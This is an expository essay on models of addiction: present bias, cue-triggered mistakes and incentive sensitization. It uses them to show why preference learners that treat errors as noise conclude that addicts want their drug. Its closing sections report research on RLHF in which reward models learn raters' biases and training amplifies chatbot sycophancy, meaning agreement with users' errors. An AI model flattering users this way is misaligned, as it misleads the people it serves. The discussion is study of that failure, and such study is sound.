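The size of smokers' response to a future price rise might be more informative. Naive smokers expect to smoke little next year anyway, so next year's price hardly matters to them. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that this could explain why temporary and permanent price changes have similar effects in the cigarette data. Economists who assume that smokers plan consistently can explain this only if smokers are implausibly impatient. Gruber and Köszegi hoped to estimate β by comparing responses to nearer and more distant price rises,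 but their data were too imprecise.

### A tax to protect smokers from themselves

The two models disagree much more about policy. If smokers are following a consistent plan, a government has reason to tax cigarettes only for the harm they do to other people, which one official US estimate put at about 33 cents a pack. If smokers are present-biased, part of the harm to themselves is also a reason for a tax, because they did not give it full weight when they chose to smoke.

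Gruber and Köszegi estimated the harm smokers do to themselves by counting only early death. Smokers die 6.1 years early on average, and they valued each lost year at $99,110, using standard estimates of what people will pay to avoid a risk of death. This comes to $30.45 a pack. They assumed a mild bias, with β at 0.9 over a month and no other discounting. A smoker with this bias ignores a tenth of the harm, or about $3.05 a pack.

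The best tax is less than that, because a sophisticated smoker already holds back a little to make tomorrow's choice easier. The difference depends on how quickly the addictive stock decays and how strongly it drives further smoking. If 60% of the stock decays each month, and each extra unit of stock leads to 0.7 extra units of smoking, the best tax is $1.70. Across the values Gruber and Köszegi tried, it ranged from $0.33 to $2.89. The lowest figures require smoking to adjust very slowly after a price change, but in the data most of the adjustment happened within six months. They therefore took about $1 as a minimum, when the average US cigarette tax was 65 cents.

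The figure depends heavily on the value placed on a year of life and on β, which they chose rather than measured. But several of their choices kept it low. They left out all illness before death, and a naive smoker would need a higher tax. They also judged the smoker's welfare by the long-run view, with β set to 1, and a critic could ask why that view should take priority. Part of their answer is that, in their model, a small tax makes the smoker better off as judged on any evening, including tonight. The smoker loses almost nothing by smoking slightly less tonight and gains from smoking less on later evenings.

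Cigarette taxes fall most heavily on the poor. In US data from the late 1990s, the quarter of households with the lowest incomes spent 3.2% of their income on cigarettes, compared with 0.4% for the highest quarter. Gruber and Köszegi (2002), in *A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads*, argue that this can be misleading if smokers are present-biased. Poorer smokers cut back more when prices rise, so the tax does more to help them control their smoking, and in most versions of the model this benefit outweighs what they pay. The argument fails if poorer people are instead more impatient in the ordinary sense, with a lower δ, because they would then care less about the future harm that the tax prevents.

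### How present-biased are people?

Researchers usually measure present bias by offering people sums of money at different dates. *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* combines 86 studies and, after correcting for selective reporting, estimates β at 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) covers 220 estimates from experiments in which people divide a budget between an earlier and a later date. It also finds present bias on average, with wide variation between studies and a modest tendency to over-report it.

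Money may be the wrong thing to measure, because the theory is about when people enjoy things, and someone who receives $20 today need not spend it today. A person who foresees their own present bias might even ask for the money later, to keep it out of reach. The psychiatrist George Ainslie, who did much of the early work on hyperbolic discounting, gives another reason in *Picoeconomics of Addiction* (2018). People learn to be consistent about money because others exploit them if they are not. For example, a dealer could buy an inconsistent person's winter coat cheaply every spring and sell it back at a higher price every autumn. Nobody enforces the same discipline on a person deciding whether to have a cigarette.

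Measured present bias also depends on how soon the earliest payment arrives. In *How Soon is Now?*, researchers in Kenya paid 494 people through a mobile-money system that could deliver cash within moments. They estimated β at 0.902 to 0.924 when the earliest payment arrived straight after the session, but found no clear present bias when it arrived at the end of the same working day. Many older experiments that found little bias may therefore not have offered truly immediate payments.

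Both objections suggest that money experiments understate present bias for drugs. Even so, the average estimates are too mild to explain the smoker in the example. With β at 0.75, a person smokes for a pleasure of 6 only if the later harm is below 8, and with β at 0.938 only if it is below 6.4. To smoke despite a harm of 10, a person needs a β below 0.6. Average present bias can explain why people smoke when it is somewhat bad for them in their own judgment, and these small daily mistakes add up over decades. Present bias can explain ruinous addictions only if addicts are more biased than most people, or if there is also another cause.

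### Do drug users discount more steeply?

Many studies have compared drug users with other people, usually by asking them to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. *The Predictive Value of Impulsivity and Risk-Taking Measures for Substance Use* summarises two large meta-analyses, which both found that users discount later rewards more steeply. The average effect was small and varied widely between studies. It was stronger when researchers measured the severity of a person's drug problem rather than how much the person used.

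People with a clinical diagnosis discount more steeply than controls by about half a standard deviation, according to *The Effects of Citalopram and Thalamic Dopamine D2/3 Receptor Availability on Decision-Making*. If discounting follows a bell curve in both groups, about 69% of patients discount more steeply than the average control. With so much overlap, individual studies can easily disagree. The citalopram study found no difference between people with alcohol dependence and controls, but it was so small that it had only a 22% chance of detecting one. *Decomposing decision mechanisms in female substance use disorder* found no significant difference for gains of money either. In *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting*, which surveyed 97 people repeatedly in daily life, steeper discounting went with more tobacco use but not with more alcohol or cannabis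 use.

Addiction could also cause steep discounting. Someone in withdrawal, or short of money because of a drug habit, has good reason to want cash today. If drug use makes people less patient, a value-learning system that estimated an addict's discounting from current behaviour would be measuring an effect of the drug.

Steep discounting of delayed rewards probably both contributes to drug use and results from it, but the evidence is indirect. *Pharmacological Modulation of Temporal Discounting*, a review of 19 studies, found that single doses of several drugs, including the opioid oxycodone and the sedative diazepam, left discounting unchanged, but a single dose reveals little about years of use. Some studies also find steeper discounting among people with gambling problems, who have not taken a drug that could have caused it (Weinsztok, Brassard and colleagues, 2021, *Delay Discounting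 in Established and Proposed Behavioral Addictions*). *Episodic future thinking modulates delay discounting in individuals with problematic substance use* (Chen, Wang and Fan, 2026) reviews experiments in which drug users vividly imagined events in their own future. Doing so reduced both their discounting and their drug use, as one would expect if discounting contributes to use, though the exercise might also reduce use in another way, such as by improving mood.

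Even if steep discounting leads to addiction, that alone does not favour present bias over a consistent plan as the explanation. These studies typically summarise a person's choices in a single number, the k of the hyperbolic formula, and a high k can reflect either present bias or plain impatience. Becker and Murphy predicted that impatient people would be more prone to harmful addictions even when they plan consistently. Someone who is impatient (has a low δ) but not present-biased would take $50 now over $100 next year, and would also take $50 in five years over $100 in six. Only a person who switches to the $100 when both payments are far away has shown present bias.

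## Can a cue make people take a drug they do not prefer?

A present-biased smoker lights up because smoking seems worth it at that moment. Some addicts, however, describe acting against their own judgment. The pharmacologist Avram Goldstein wrote of a heroin user who felt a sudden craving and rushed out to find the drug, knowing even then that doing so was disastrous. Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, argue that neither a consistent plan nor present bias can explain this, because both theories assume that people do what seems best to them when they act.

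In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) argue that cues, such as a smell, a place or a television advertisement that a person has come to associate with a drug, can fix the person's attention on the drug so completely that they take it whatever their preferences are. They call this state the hot mode. In the cold mode, people consider all their options and foresee the consequences. The theory has three premises: addicts often use drugs by mistake, experience makes people sensitive to the cues that trigger these mistakes, and addicts know this about themselves and plan around it.

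Attention can affect self-control. The psychologist Walter Mischel and colleagues told children that they could have a small treat at any time, or a better one if they waited for the experimenter to return. Children waited much more patiently when the small treat was covered, although covering it changed neither the treats nor the wait.

### The model

The model divides life into periods and ranks a person's addiction from state 0 (they have never used the drug) to state S (the most addicted). Using the drug moves the person up one state, and abstaining moves them down one, though never back to 0. They begin each period in the cold mode and choose how to spend it:

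- Exposure, such as going to a party where the drug is available, is the most enjoyable activity and the most likely to produce a cue.
- Avoidance, such as reading at home, is less enjoyable but also less risky.
- Rehabilitation is less enjoyable still and may cost money, but the drug is not available there.

Chance then determines whether a cue sets off the hot mode. The probability of this, p, is zero for someone who has never used the drug, and typically rises with past use. If a cue strikes, the person takes the drug unless they are in rehabilitation. Otherwise they do what they planned. Someone in state s has four plans worth considering:

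| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Exposure, using the drug deliberately | u_E + b_E + δV(s + 1) |
| Exposure, abstaining unless a cue strikes | u_E + p_E × b_E + δ[(1 − p_E) × V(s − 1) + p_E × V(s + 1)] |
| Avoidance, abstaining unless a cue strikes | u_A + p_A × b_A + δ[(1 − p_A) × V(s − 1) + p_A × V(s + 1)] |
| Rehabilitation | u_R − c + δV(s − 1) |

The letters E, A and R stand for the three activities. In each row, u is how enjoyable the activity is without the drug, b is the extra enjoyment from the drug, and c is the cost of rehabilitation. V(s + 1) is the value of the rest of the person's life if they use the drug now, V(s − 1) is its value if they abstain, and δ is the usual weight on the future. The person picks the plan with the highest value, and that value is V(s). In the published version, Bernheim and Rangel write all four plans as one expression:

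u + σb + δ[(1 − σ) × V(s − 1) + σ × V(s + 1)]

Here σ is the chance of taking the drug, which is 1 for deliberate use, p for an attempt to abstain, and 0 in rehabilitation.

The person enjoys the drug and cares about the future just as much in the hot mode as in the cold mode. Taking the drug in the hot mode is therefore a mistake by the person's own standards whenever they would have abstained in the cold mode. The drug also doesn't have to become more rewarding with use, as it does in Becker and Murphy's theory. An addict can enjoy it less each year and still take it more often, because cues trigger use more often.

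### How much is it worth to avoid a cue?

For the smoker in the earlier example, on the cue account, the pleasure b is 6 and the later harm, δ[V(s − 1) − V(s + 1)], is 10, so each evening of smoking makes the smoker worse off by 4. If a night out brings a 90% chance of a cue, it carries an expected loss of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Suppose that staying in reduces the chance to 20%, and so the expected loss to 0.8. Staying in is worthwhile if

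u_E − u_A < (p_E − p_A) × (later harm − pleasure) = 0.7 × 4 = 2.8

The smoker will therefore give up to 2.8 units of enjoyment to avoid the cue. If an evening at home is 2 units less enjoyable than a night out, the smoker stays in and smokes on about 20 of every 100 evenings. If it is 3 units less enjoyable, the smoker goes out and smokes on about 90. Two people who feel the same about cigarettes can thus have very different smoking records because one of them finds evenings at home duller.

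### Deliberate and unwanted use

The model also allows for deliberate use, which is the best plan whenever the pleasure of the drug exceeds its later harm. Light use of alcohol or cocaine often does little damage, so a person may begin deliberately. As the harm grows, they decide to abstain but still go to parties, then start to avoid the parties, and finally enter rehabilitation. Bernheim and Rangel call the last stage resignation. Someone who has already lost their job, friends and health has little more to lose from another dose, and may deliberately start using again. Bernheim and Rangel say this is common among long-term users of crack and heroin.

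Over a lifetime, a person's drug use can be deliberate at first, unwanted for years, and deliberate again at the end. Entering rehabilitation doesn't always mean that someone wants to quit. Some heroin users go in to restore the high, which fades with heavy use, and fully expect to start again when they leave. Cues can also be harmless. If drinking coffee every day is the best plan for someone, they would drink it anyway, so it makes no difference if the smell sometimes prompts them to.

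Bernheim and Rangel doubt that large taxes on addictive drugs do users much good. In their theory, people in the hot mode ignore the price, so a tax changes only what they do in the cold mode, when they are not making a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel concede that a small tax could help if people in the hot mode respond enough to prices. In Gruber and Köszegi's model, by contrast, smokers are present-biased and benefit from a substantial tax.

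The model makes recovery too hard. Anyone who has used the drug always has some chance of meeting a cue, so nobody ever quits for certain. In reality, many people who abuse drugs in their twenties stop without treatment by their thirties or forties. *Cue-Triggered Addiction and Natural Recovery* extends the model to allow for this by assuming that drug use becomes less rewarding and impulse control improves with age.

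### When a cue changes tastes instead

In Laibson's *A Cue-Theory of Consumption* (2001), by contrast, once a cue has accompanied a good often enough, its presence increases how much a person gains from consuming the good. The person still chooses rationally, so taking the drug is the best choice given the taste that the cue has created.

The two theories can predict the same behaviour. The table gives one possible set of values for the smoker's evening, with the later harm of smoking already subtracted.

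| Evening | If cues change tastes | If cues trigger mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| No cue, no cigarette | 0 | 0 |
| No cue, cigarette | −4 | −4 |
| Cue, no cigarette | −8 | 0 |
| Cue, cigarette | −6 | −4 |

In both columns, the smoker smokes when there is a cue and abstains when there is not. If cues change tastes, a cue makes it miserable to go without a cigarette, and smoking relieves some of the misery. A system that hides the cigarettes as soon as the smoker sees a lighter would then make the smoker worse off by 2. If cues instead trigger mistakes, the same system would make the smoker better off by 4. Even with an exact record of when each cue occurred and what the smoker did next, a value learner could not determine whether hiding the cigarettes helped or harmed the smoker.

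Seeing the smoker avoid cues would not settle the question either, because in both columns the smoker is better off if the cue never appears. Laibson's model also predicts that people will spend resources to manage their cues.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest that people's choice of treatment is more revealing. Many addicts enter clinics because they expect cravings and do not want to act on them. If a craving made the drug worth taking, patients should instead prefer a clinic that supplies the drug on request, in case a craving comes. They should also have no use for disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking alcohol unpleasant.

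This argument is weaker if people crave a drug less when they cannot get it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) cites a study of flight attendants who smoke. They typically felt no craving during a long flight until it was nearly over and they could soon smoke. A clinic without drugs may likewise reduce craving, and if it does, choosing to enter one makes sense even if cues change tastes.

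Some later models lie between the two theories. *A Foundation for Cue-Triggered Behavior* represents a person as a cold self and a hot self, each with its own preferences, and a cue gives the hot self more influence over the decision. Its tests of the model combine people's choices with other kinds of data.

### Wanting and liking

Work by Robinson and Berridge, two psychologists at the University of Michigan, provides the main scientific support for the idea that people can pursue a drug out of proportion to its value to them. They distinguish wanting, the pull towards a reward, from liking, the pleasure of having it. Most scientists once believed the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. In the 1980s, Berridge and colleagues destroyed 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas of rats. The rats stopped eating, drinking and seeking any other reward, but they still licked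 their lips as much as normal rats when researchers put a sweet liquid into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without any sign that they enjoyed it more.

In a theory of addiction first published in 1993, Robinson and Berridge proposed that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system in susceptible people react more strongly to the drug and its cues, and that this change can last for years. Wanting grows, while liking stays the same or declines. This could explain why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended, when they no longer expect to enjoy the drug much.

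Among patients with Parkinson's disease who take medicines that act directly on dopamine receptors, up to 45% may develop strong new urges, for example to gamble, shop or binge on food. Others crave far more of their dopamine medicine than doctors have prescribed, although they do not necessarily like it more than other patients do. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both were worthless and that they were choosing equally between them, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

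People who are addicted to a drug may still enjoy it, however. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more and more, and their liking for it stayed high. Liking a drug is also different from preferring to take it. A smoker who greatly enjoys cigarettes may prefer to quit because of the later harm, and one who no longer enjoys them may prefer to continue because quitting is so unpleasant. The research shows that something other than pleasure can drive drug use, but to show that the use is a mistake, one also needs to know how the person weighs everything else that matters to them.

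### A drug that inflates its own value

In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), the neuroscientist David Redish proposed another way that drug use could increase beyond what its rewards would explain. His model uses a standard theory of learning, in which the brain estimates how good each action is. After each experience, it compares the outcome with its estimate and corrects part of the error. Dopamine carries this error signal. Once the estimate is accurate, the error is zero and learning stops.

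Redish suggested that addictive drugs disrupt this process by releasing dopamine directly. The brain then registers the drug as better than expected and raises its estimate with each use, however high the estimate is. Suppose a food and a drug both give a pleasure of 6, and the brain corrects half of the error each time. The estimate for the food rises from 0 to 3, then 4.5, and levels off at 6. If the drug adds 2 to the error signal and keeps the signal from falling below 2, the estimate for the drug rises from 0 to 4, then 6, then 7, and keeps rising by 1 with each use. After twenty uses it has reached 24, although the pleasure is still 6.

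This person compares their options and chooses the one with the highest estimate, rather than acting by reflex. A value learner could therefore recover the 24 quite accurately and still overstate the pleasure by a factor of four. But the model's most distinctive prediction has not held up well. If a drug always seems better than expected, animals should keep learning about new cues for it even when an old cue already predicts it perfectly. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler found in 2007 that rats receiving cocaine largely ignored the new cue, much as they do with food. Drugs may well inflate their own learned value, but probably not without limit.

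### Veterans who left the cues behind

If cues drive relapse, people who move away from them should relapse less. The sociologist Lee Robins and colleagues studied US soldiers who had become addicted to heroin or opium in Vietnam. After coming home, the soldiers relapsed much less often than other young male addicts in the same period. About half used heroin again, but only about one in eight became addicted again within three years. Bernheim and Rangel think this is plausibly because the veterans encountered fewer of the sights and situations they associated with the drug.

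The return home changed more than the cues around the soldiers. Heroin was harder to find and more expensive in the United States, and the soldiers had left behind the stress of war, which is the change that Becker and Murphy emphasise. A theory based on cues also has trouble explaining why so many veterans used heroin again without relapsing into addiction, since a taste of the drug is supposed to be one of the strongest cues. Their experience is good evidence that surroundings matter a great deal in addiction, but cues are only one part of those surroundings.

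### Recent evidence in people

Scientists still disagree about whether the dopamine theory applies to opioids such as heroin. Robinson and Berridge (2026) review the dispute and defend their own theory in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*. In one brain-scanning study, injected heroin gave dependent users a high but produced no measurable rise in dopamine, and the same group later repeated the result. Other groups detected a rise after giving morphine or the opioid remifentanil to people who were not dependent on opioids. Robinson and Berridge point out that the scans miss small changes, and that the heroin users had taken methadone only a day earlier, which could have masked the effect. They accept that the evidence is scant and somewhat contradictory.

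The evidence on cues is more consistent. In heroin users, pictures related to the drug activate the brain's reward areas more than pictures of tasty food do, while people who do not use heroin show the reverse. Users with stronger cravings and brain responses to cues are more likely to relapse. A meta-analysis that Robinson and Berridge cite in their earlier review found that each one-unit increase in measures of cue response and craving more than doubled the odds of later drug use or relapse. Researchers have yet to compare cue responses in persistently addicted people with those in recreational users who can stop when they wish, which would be an important test.

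Craving is hard to measure. *Multimodal Psychophysiological Assessment of Craving in Patients With Alcohol Dependence* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of only 0.19 between how much people said they craved a drug and how strongly its cues held their attention, so one measure accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. It is also unclear how far wanting and liking separate outside addiction. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) accepts that the two can separate in addiction, but treats this as a departure from the normal case, in which people want things because they find them rewarding.

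There is good evidence that cues make people crave drugs and help predict who will relapse. This evidence does not distinguish between Laibson's theory and Bernheim and Rangel's, because a cue that made the drug truly worth more to a person would also increase craving, brain activity and drug use.

### Addicts respond to incentives

Some researchers argue that addicts are never really compelled to take drugs. Addicts often choose when to use, cut back when prices rise, and resist for a while if the reward or threat is large enough. These facts would be surprising if drug use were a reflex.

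Bernheim and Rangel can explain some of drug users' responses to incentives, because people in their model respond to incentives in the cold mode. A higher price can make someone give up deliberate use or start avoiding cues. But they assume that nobody responds to incentives in the hot mode, an assumption they call extreme.

Robinson and Berridge defend a weaker idea of compulsion. They compare addiction to starvation, which makes food very hard but not impossible to refuse, and they agree that an addict is not like someone carried away by a strong wind. An addict may resist an urge many times, but has to keep doing so, and a single failure can start a binge. Someone with a 95% chance of resisting each urge would have only about an 8% chance of resisting fifty in a row.

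On this view, people can respond to incentives and still act against their own preferences. Suppose a smoker values the pleasure of a cigarette at 6 and its later harm at 10, so smoking is a loss of 4 by the smoker's own reckoning. A cue then adds an urge of 5 without making the cigarette any more enjoyable. Smoking is now ahead by 1, so the smoker lights up. A price rise that cost the smoker 2 would prevent this. A value learner that studied how the smoker responds to prices could work out that smoking was ahead by 1 at the moment of choice, but not that the urge had contributed 5.

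## Why does a learner that treats mistakes as noise conclude that the addict wants the drug?

A noise-based learner assumes that people's only failing is random error, which it measures with a single number, α. The smoker in the earlier example smoked on 90 of 100 evenings. If the present-bias or the cue account is right, each of those evenings left the smoker worse off by 4. That loss is the value the learner ought to find here, though whether it is the right measure of the smoker's good is a separate question. From this record, the learner instead infers that the smoker gains from smoking, and it becomes more certain with every evening it observes.

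### What 90 evenings out of 100 imply

Let v be the net value of an evening's smoking, counting both the pleasure and the later harm. The formula for noisy choice then gives

log [P(smoke) / P(abstain)] = α × v

The smoker smoked nine times as often as they abstained, so the best estimate of α × v is ln 9, or about 2.2. The record determines only this product. If α is 2.2, smoking is worth 1, as in the consistent-plan account. If α is 0.5, it is worth 4.4. But α cannot be negative in these models, because that would mean the person tends to pick whatever is worse. So v has to be positive, and the learner must conclude that the smoker wants to smoke, though it may be uncertain how much.

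Now suppose the learner considers the true value, −4. The chance of smoking is then 1/(1 + e^(4α)), which is never more than 50%, and reaches 50% only when α is 0 and the smoker picks at random. The best a noise model can do for a smoker who would be better off abstaining is to treat every evening as a coin toss. The probability of the exact record under each hypothesis is

- wants to smoke: 0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁵
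- would rather abstain: 0.5¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻³¹

Both numbers are tiny because any particular sequence of 100 evenings is unlikely, but their ratio favours "wants to smoke" by about 10¹⁶ to 1.

More data usually helps to correct a wrong estimate, but here it makes the error firmer. If the smoker keeps smoking on 90% of evenings, the odds grow like this:

| Evenings observed | Odds in favour of "wants to smoke" |
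|---|---|
| 10 | 40 to 1 |
| 30 | 60,000 to 1 |
| 100 | 10¹⁶ to 1 |
| 365 | 10⁵⁸ to 1 |

Strong initial doubts do not help for long. If the learner started with odds of a million to one that smoking was bad for this person, about 38 evenings would bring those odds down to even.

Studying the smoker's other choices makes the learner's error worse, because the more sensible those choices are, the more strongly it concludes that smoking is sensible too. Suppose the smoker's choices of food, clothes and bus routes all suggest an α of 2.2. Someone that reliable would smoke on only about one evening in 6,600 if smoking were worth −4 to them, so the learner treats regular smoking as strong evidence against that value.

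### Why random error cannot reverse a preference

Random error pulls choices towards an even split. A person who strongly prefers to abstain might, with enough noise, smoke on 10%, 30% or nearly 50% of evenings, but noise alone would not take them past 50%. Noise can therefore make a preference look weaker than it is, but it can't make it look reversed, except by luck in a short record. This holds for any rule under which a person picks the better of two options more than half the time.

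Present bias and cues both push a person toward the drug, so they can make the person choose it more than half the time. More ordinary failings can also push in one direction. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a learner that watches the key-presses of someone who repeatedly forgets their passwords and has to reset them. Because the person makes this mistake so regularly, the learner might infer that they intend to keep resetting passwords.

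A noise-based learner treats the ten evenings without a cigarette as the mistakes, so a system that relied on it might remind the smoker to buy cigarettes, or order them before they ran out. If this led the smoker to smoke on those ten evenings too, the system would calculate a gain of 10 (at α = 2.2), while the smoker would lose 40.

Quitting would not quickly change the learner's estimate either. Suppose the smoker stops after the hundredth evening. A learner that assumes fixed preferences and weighs all evenings equally will keep estimating a positive v until smoke-free evenings outnumber the 90 with cigarettes, which takes 81 evenings in a row. For more than eleven weeks, it would treat the smoker's success as a series of errors. Giving recent evenings more weight would shorten this period, but a relapse would then restore the old estimate just as quickly.

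### Telling the learner about past consumption

So far the learner has treated every evening alike, although addiction changes how a cigarette feels. An obvious improvement is to include the addictive stock, S, in its description of the situation. It can then estimate a separate value for smoking at each level of past use:

log [P(smoke at S) / P(abstain at S)] = α × (gain now at S − δ × later harm at S)

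The later harm is how much better the smoker's best possible future is if they abstain tonight than if they smoke. The improved learner assumes the smoker makes the same trade-off as Becker and Murphy's addict, with random error added, so it estimates a model of rational addiction. It searches for the amounts of tolerance, reinforcement and harm that would make the smoker's recorded choices a sensible plan.

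For example, suppose the person smokes on half of the evenings after a smoke-free one and on 94% of the evenings after a cigarette, which also averages 90%. With α at 2.2, the learner infers that smoking is worth 0 after a smoke-free evening and 1.3 after an evening of smoking. It has correctly found that smoking leads to more smoking, and it will predict tomorrow evening better than before. But neither value is negative, so it still infers no harm in supplying cigarettes.

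Giving the learner medical knowledge doesn't correct the conclusion either. Suppose the designers tell it that an evening's smoking does later harm worth 10, and that the smoker counts this harm in full. The net value must still be 1 to fit the record, so the learner raises its estimate of the pleasure to 11. The greater the harm, the more pleasure it infers. If the designers instead fix the pleasure at its true value of 6 and let δ vary, the learner can fit the record only by lowering δ to 0.5, and it concludes that the smoker cares little about the future.

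Such a learner assumes that, apart from random slips, the addict does what is best at every step. It can therefore represent an unhappy addict, but not one who keeps making a plan and breaking it.

### A procrastinator observed for nine days

In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, which lowers her utility by 1, or relaxes, which leaves it unchanged. If she works, she later receives a reward R, which shrinks very slightly with each day she waits and is unavailable after the deadline. The learner knows how much working lowers her utility and has to infer R from what she does.

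Alice relaxes for eight days and does the work on the ninth. A perfectly rational person would work on the first day if the reward were worth the effort, and otherwise would not work at all.

Present bias explains the delay. Suppose Alice gives everything later than today half weight, the effort of working counts as −1, and the later reward is 4. Working today is then worth −1 + 2 = +1 to her, but working tomorrow looks like 0.5 × (4 − 1) = +1.5, so she puts it off. Although she cares about the task throughout, she makes the same comparison and delays each morning until the last day, when she works because the alternative is to get nothing.

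Steinhardt and Evans gave Alice's choices to two learners. One assumed that she was rational apart from an unknown amount of random noise. The other also allowed for the possibility that she was a hyperbolic discounter, and jointly estimated R and how steeply she discounted.

After six days of relaxing, the noise-based learner assigned a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task, meaning that R was too small to make the work worthwhile. When she finished the task on the ninth day, the learner's estimate of R returned almost to its starting value. The learner could explain eight days of delay followed by a day of work only by treating Alice's choices as more or less random, in which case they revealed almost nothing about her values. The learner that allowed for discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring. Steinhardt and Evans add that the gap between the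 two learners would be larger if Alice had more days.

This example has one invented person in a very simple setting, but it shows two different failures. For most of the nine days, the noise-based learner was confident in the wrong conclusion, and at the end it could not tell what Alice wanted. Its confidence fell only because the deadline made her act on her long-term preference once. A smoker has no such deadline and can always plan to quit after the next cigarette, so the record may never include a day that would lower the learner's confidence.

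Even when that day comes, the learner's data may not include it. Steinhardt and Evans point out that companies mostly have short records of many people, and that the long records they do have leave out most of life offline. A shopping service might have years of someone's cigarette orders but no record of the hospital visit that made them want to stop.

### A dieter who walks around the donut

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, ran a similar test on simulated people with an internal conflict. He used a common model from psychology in which a fast, automatic system 1 and a slower, deliberate system 2 jointly produce behaviour. A dieter can have a donut or a kale smoothie, and the two systems value them differently:

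| | Donut | Kale smoothie |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1 | 0 |
| System 2 | −1 | 1 |

System 2 makes the choice, but overriding system 1 takes effort, which the simulation penalizes at five times the value system 1 gives up. When both snacks are within reach, the donut is worth −1 and the kale is worth 1 − 5 = −4, so the dieter eats the donut.

Distance changes this, because system 1 discounts delayed rewards much more steeply. It multiplies them by 0.6 for each step of delay, while system 2 multiplies them by 0.99. If the dieter chooses now between snacks that are two steps away, the donut is worth −0.98 and the kale −0.82, so the dieter chooses the kale. The dieter therefore resists a distant donut but not a near one, like a present-biased smoker who plans to abstain tomorrow but smokes tonight.

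Peysakhovich placed the snacks on a grid and let the dieter walk around until reaching one of them. He simulated two types of dieter. In the naive type, system 1 expects its own preferences to be followed from the next step onwards, so resisting takes effort even before the donut is within reach, and the dieter stays well away from it. In the sophisticated type, system 1 anticipates what the dieter will actually do next, and the dieter passes one step away from the donut. Both types eat the donut if they start close enough to it.

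He then tried to recover the dieters' values from 50 slightly noisy walks with varied starting points, and repeated the exercise 16 times. The setup favored the learners, because he gave them the true discount rates and the dieters made almost no random errors (α was 100).

| Learner's assumption | Naive dieters | Sophisticated dieters |
|---|---|---|
| One rational set of values, plus noise | Wrong: they like donuts | Wrong: they like donuts |
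| Two systems, naive | Correct: only system 1 likes donuts | Wrong |
| Two systems, sophisticated | Right order of preference | Correct: only system 1 likes donuts |

The rational model assumes that a person has one consistent set of values. A dieter who starts next to the donut eats it, which such a person would do only if donuts were good for them. A learner using this model therefore concludes that the dieter would prefer a donut to nothing, but system 2 values the donut at −1, and Peysakhovich treats system 2's values as the person's true ones. The learner makes this error even though its data include dieters who take detours to avoid the donut.

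The correct two-system models succeed on data that the same models generated, which is a fairly easy test. The naive two-system model's failure on sophisticated dieters is more informative, because that model already allowed for an internal conflict and its only wrong assumption was about what system 1 expects, yet it did as badly as the rational model.

### Language models use the same formula

Chatbot developers face a large-scale version of this problem. They often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people see two replies to the same message and choose the better one. The developers use these judgements to fit a reward model, which scores each reply, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly.

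The usual formula for the reward model is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets it out:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

This is the formula for noisy choice with α fixed at 1. If raters prefer a soothing reply to a frank one 90% of the time, the soothing reply scores ln 9, or 2.2, higher, just as smoking did. The guide notes that real judgements often violate the formula's assumptions, which include that a single score captures everything people care about and that it makes no difference who is judging.

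In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study what happens when raters' mistakes favour sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong. They prove that when the formula fits raters' choices exactly, the reward model gives agreement higher scores on average whenever raters favour it on average, accounting for how strongly they prefer each reply. Training then amplifies the bias. In its idealised form, training multiplies the odds of each reply by e^(strength × score), where strength is how hard the developer pushes for high scores.

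Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time before training, and raters favour agreement by nine to one. Training at a strength of 1 raises the rate to 69%, and training at a strength of 2 raises it to 95%, so the raters' bias becomes the chatbot's normal behaviour.

Here, the kind of reply that wins more often does not necessarily score higher, because replies vary. Suppose an agreeing reply wins 60% of its comparisons against nine ordinary corrections but only 1% against a tenth, excellent one. It wins most comparisons overall, but corrections get the higher average score because the one heavy defeat outweighs the nine narrow wins. Strong objections can therefore correct a reward model. The smoker's record contains no such lopsided comparison, because the smoker chooses between the same two options every time.

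Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. On roughly 30 to 40% of questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When they generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others, as their theory predicts. They describe sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences rather than a failure of reward modelling, meaning that the reward model had learned what raters chose.

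Addiction is more like a rater's preference for replies that feel good now and do harm later than like agreement with a factual error. A rater may prefer a wrong answer because they believe it, and would change their mind if they knew better, while a smoker usually knows that smoking is harmful. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for well-being, argues that judgements made within a single session give too much weight to immediate emotional relief. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that shifts in a rater's state are a further source of bias that a Bradley–Terry model can absorb. Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode would be an extreme case of such a shift.

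### A chatbot that recommends a relapse

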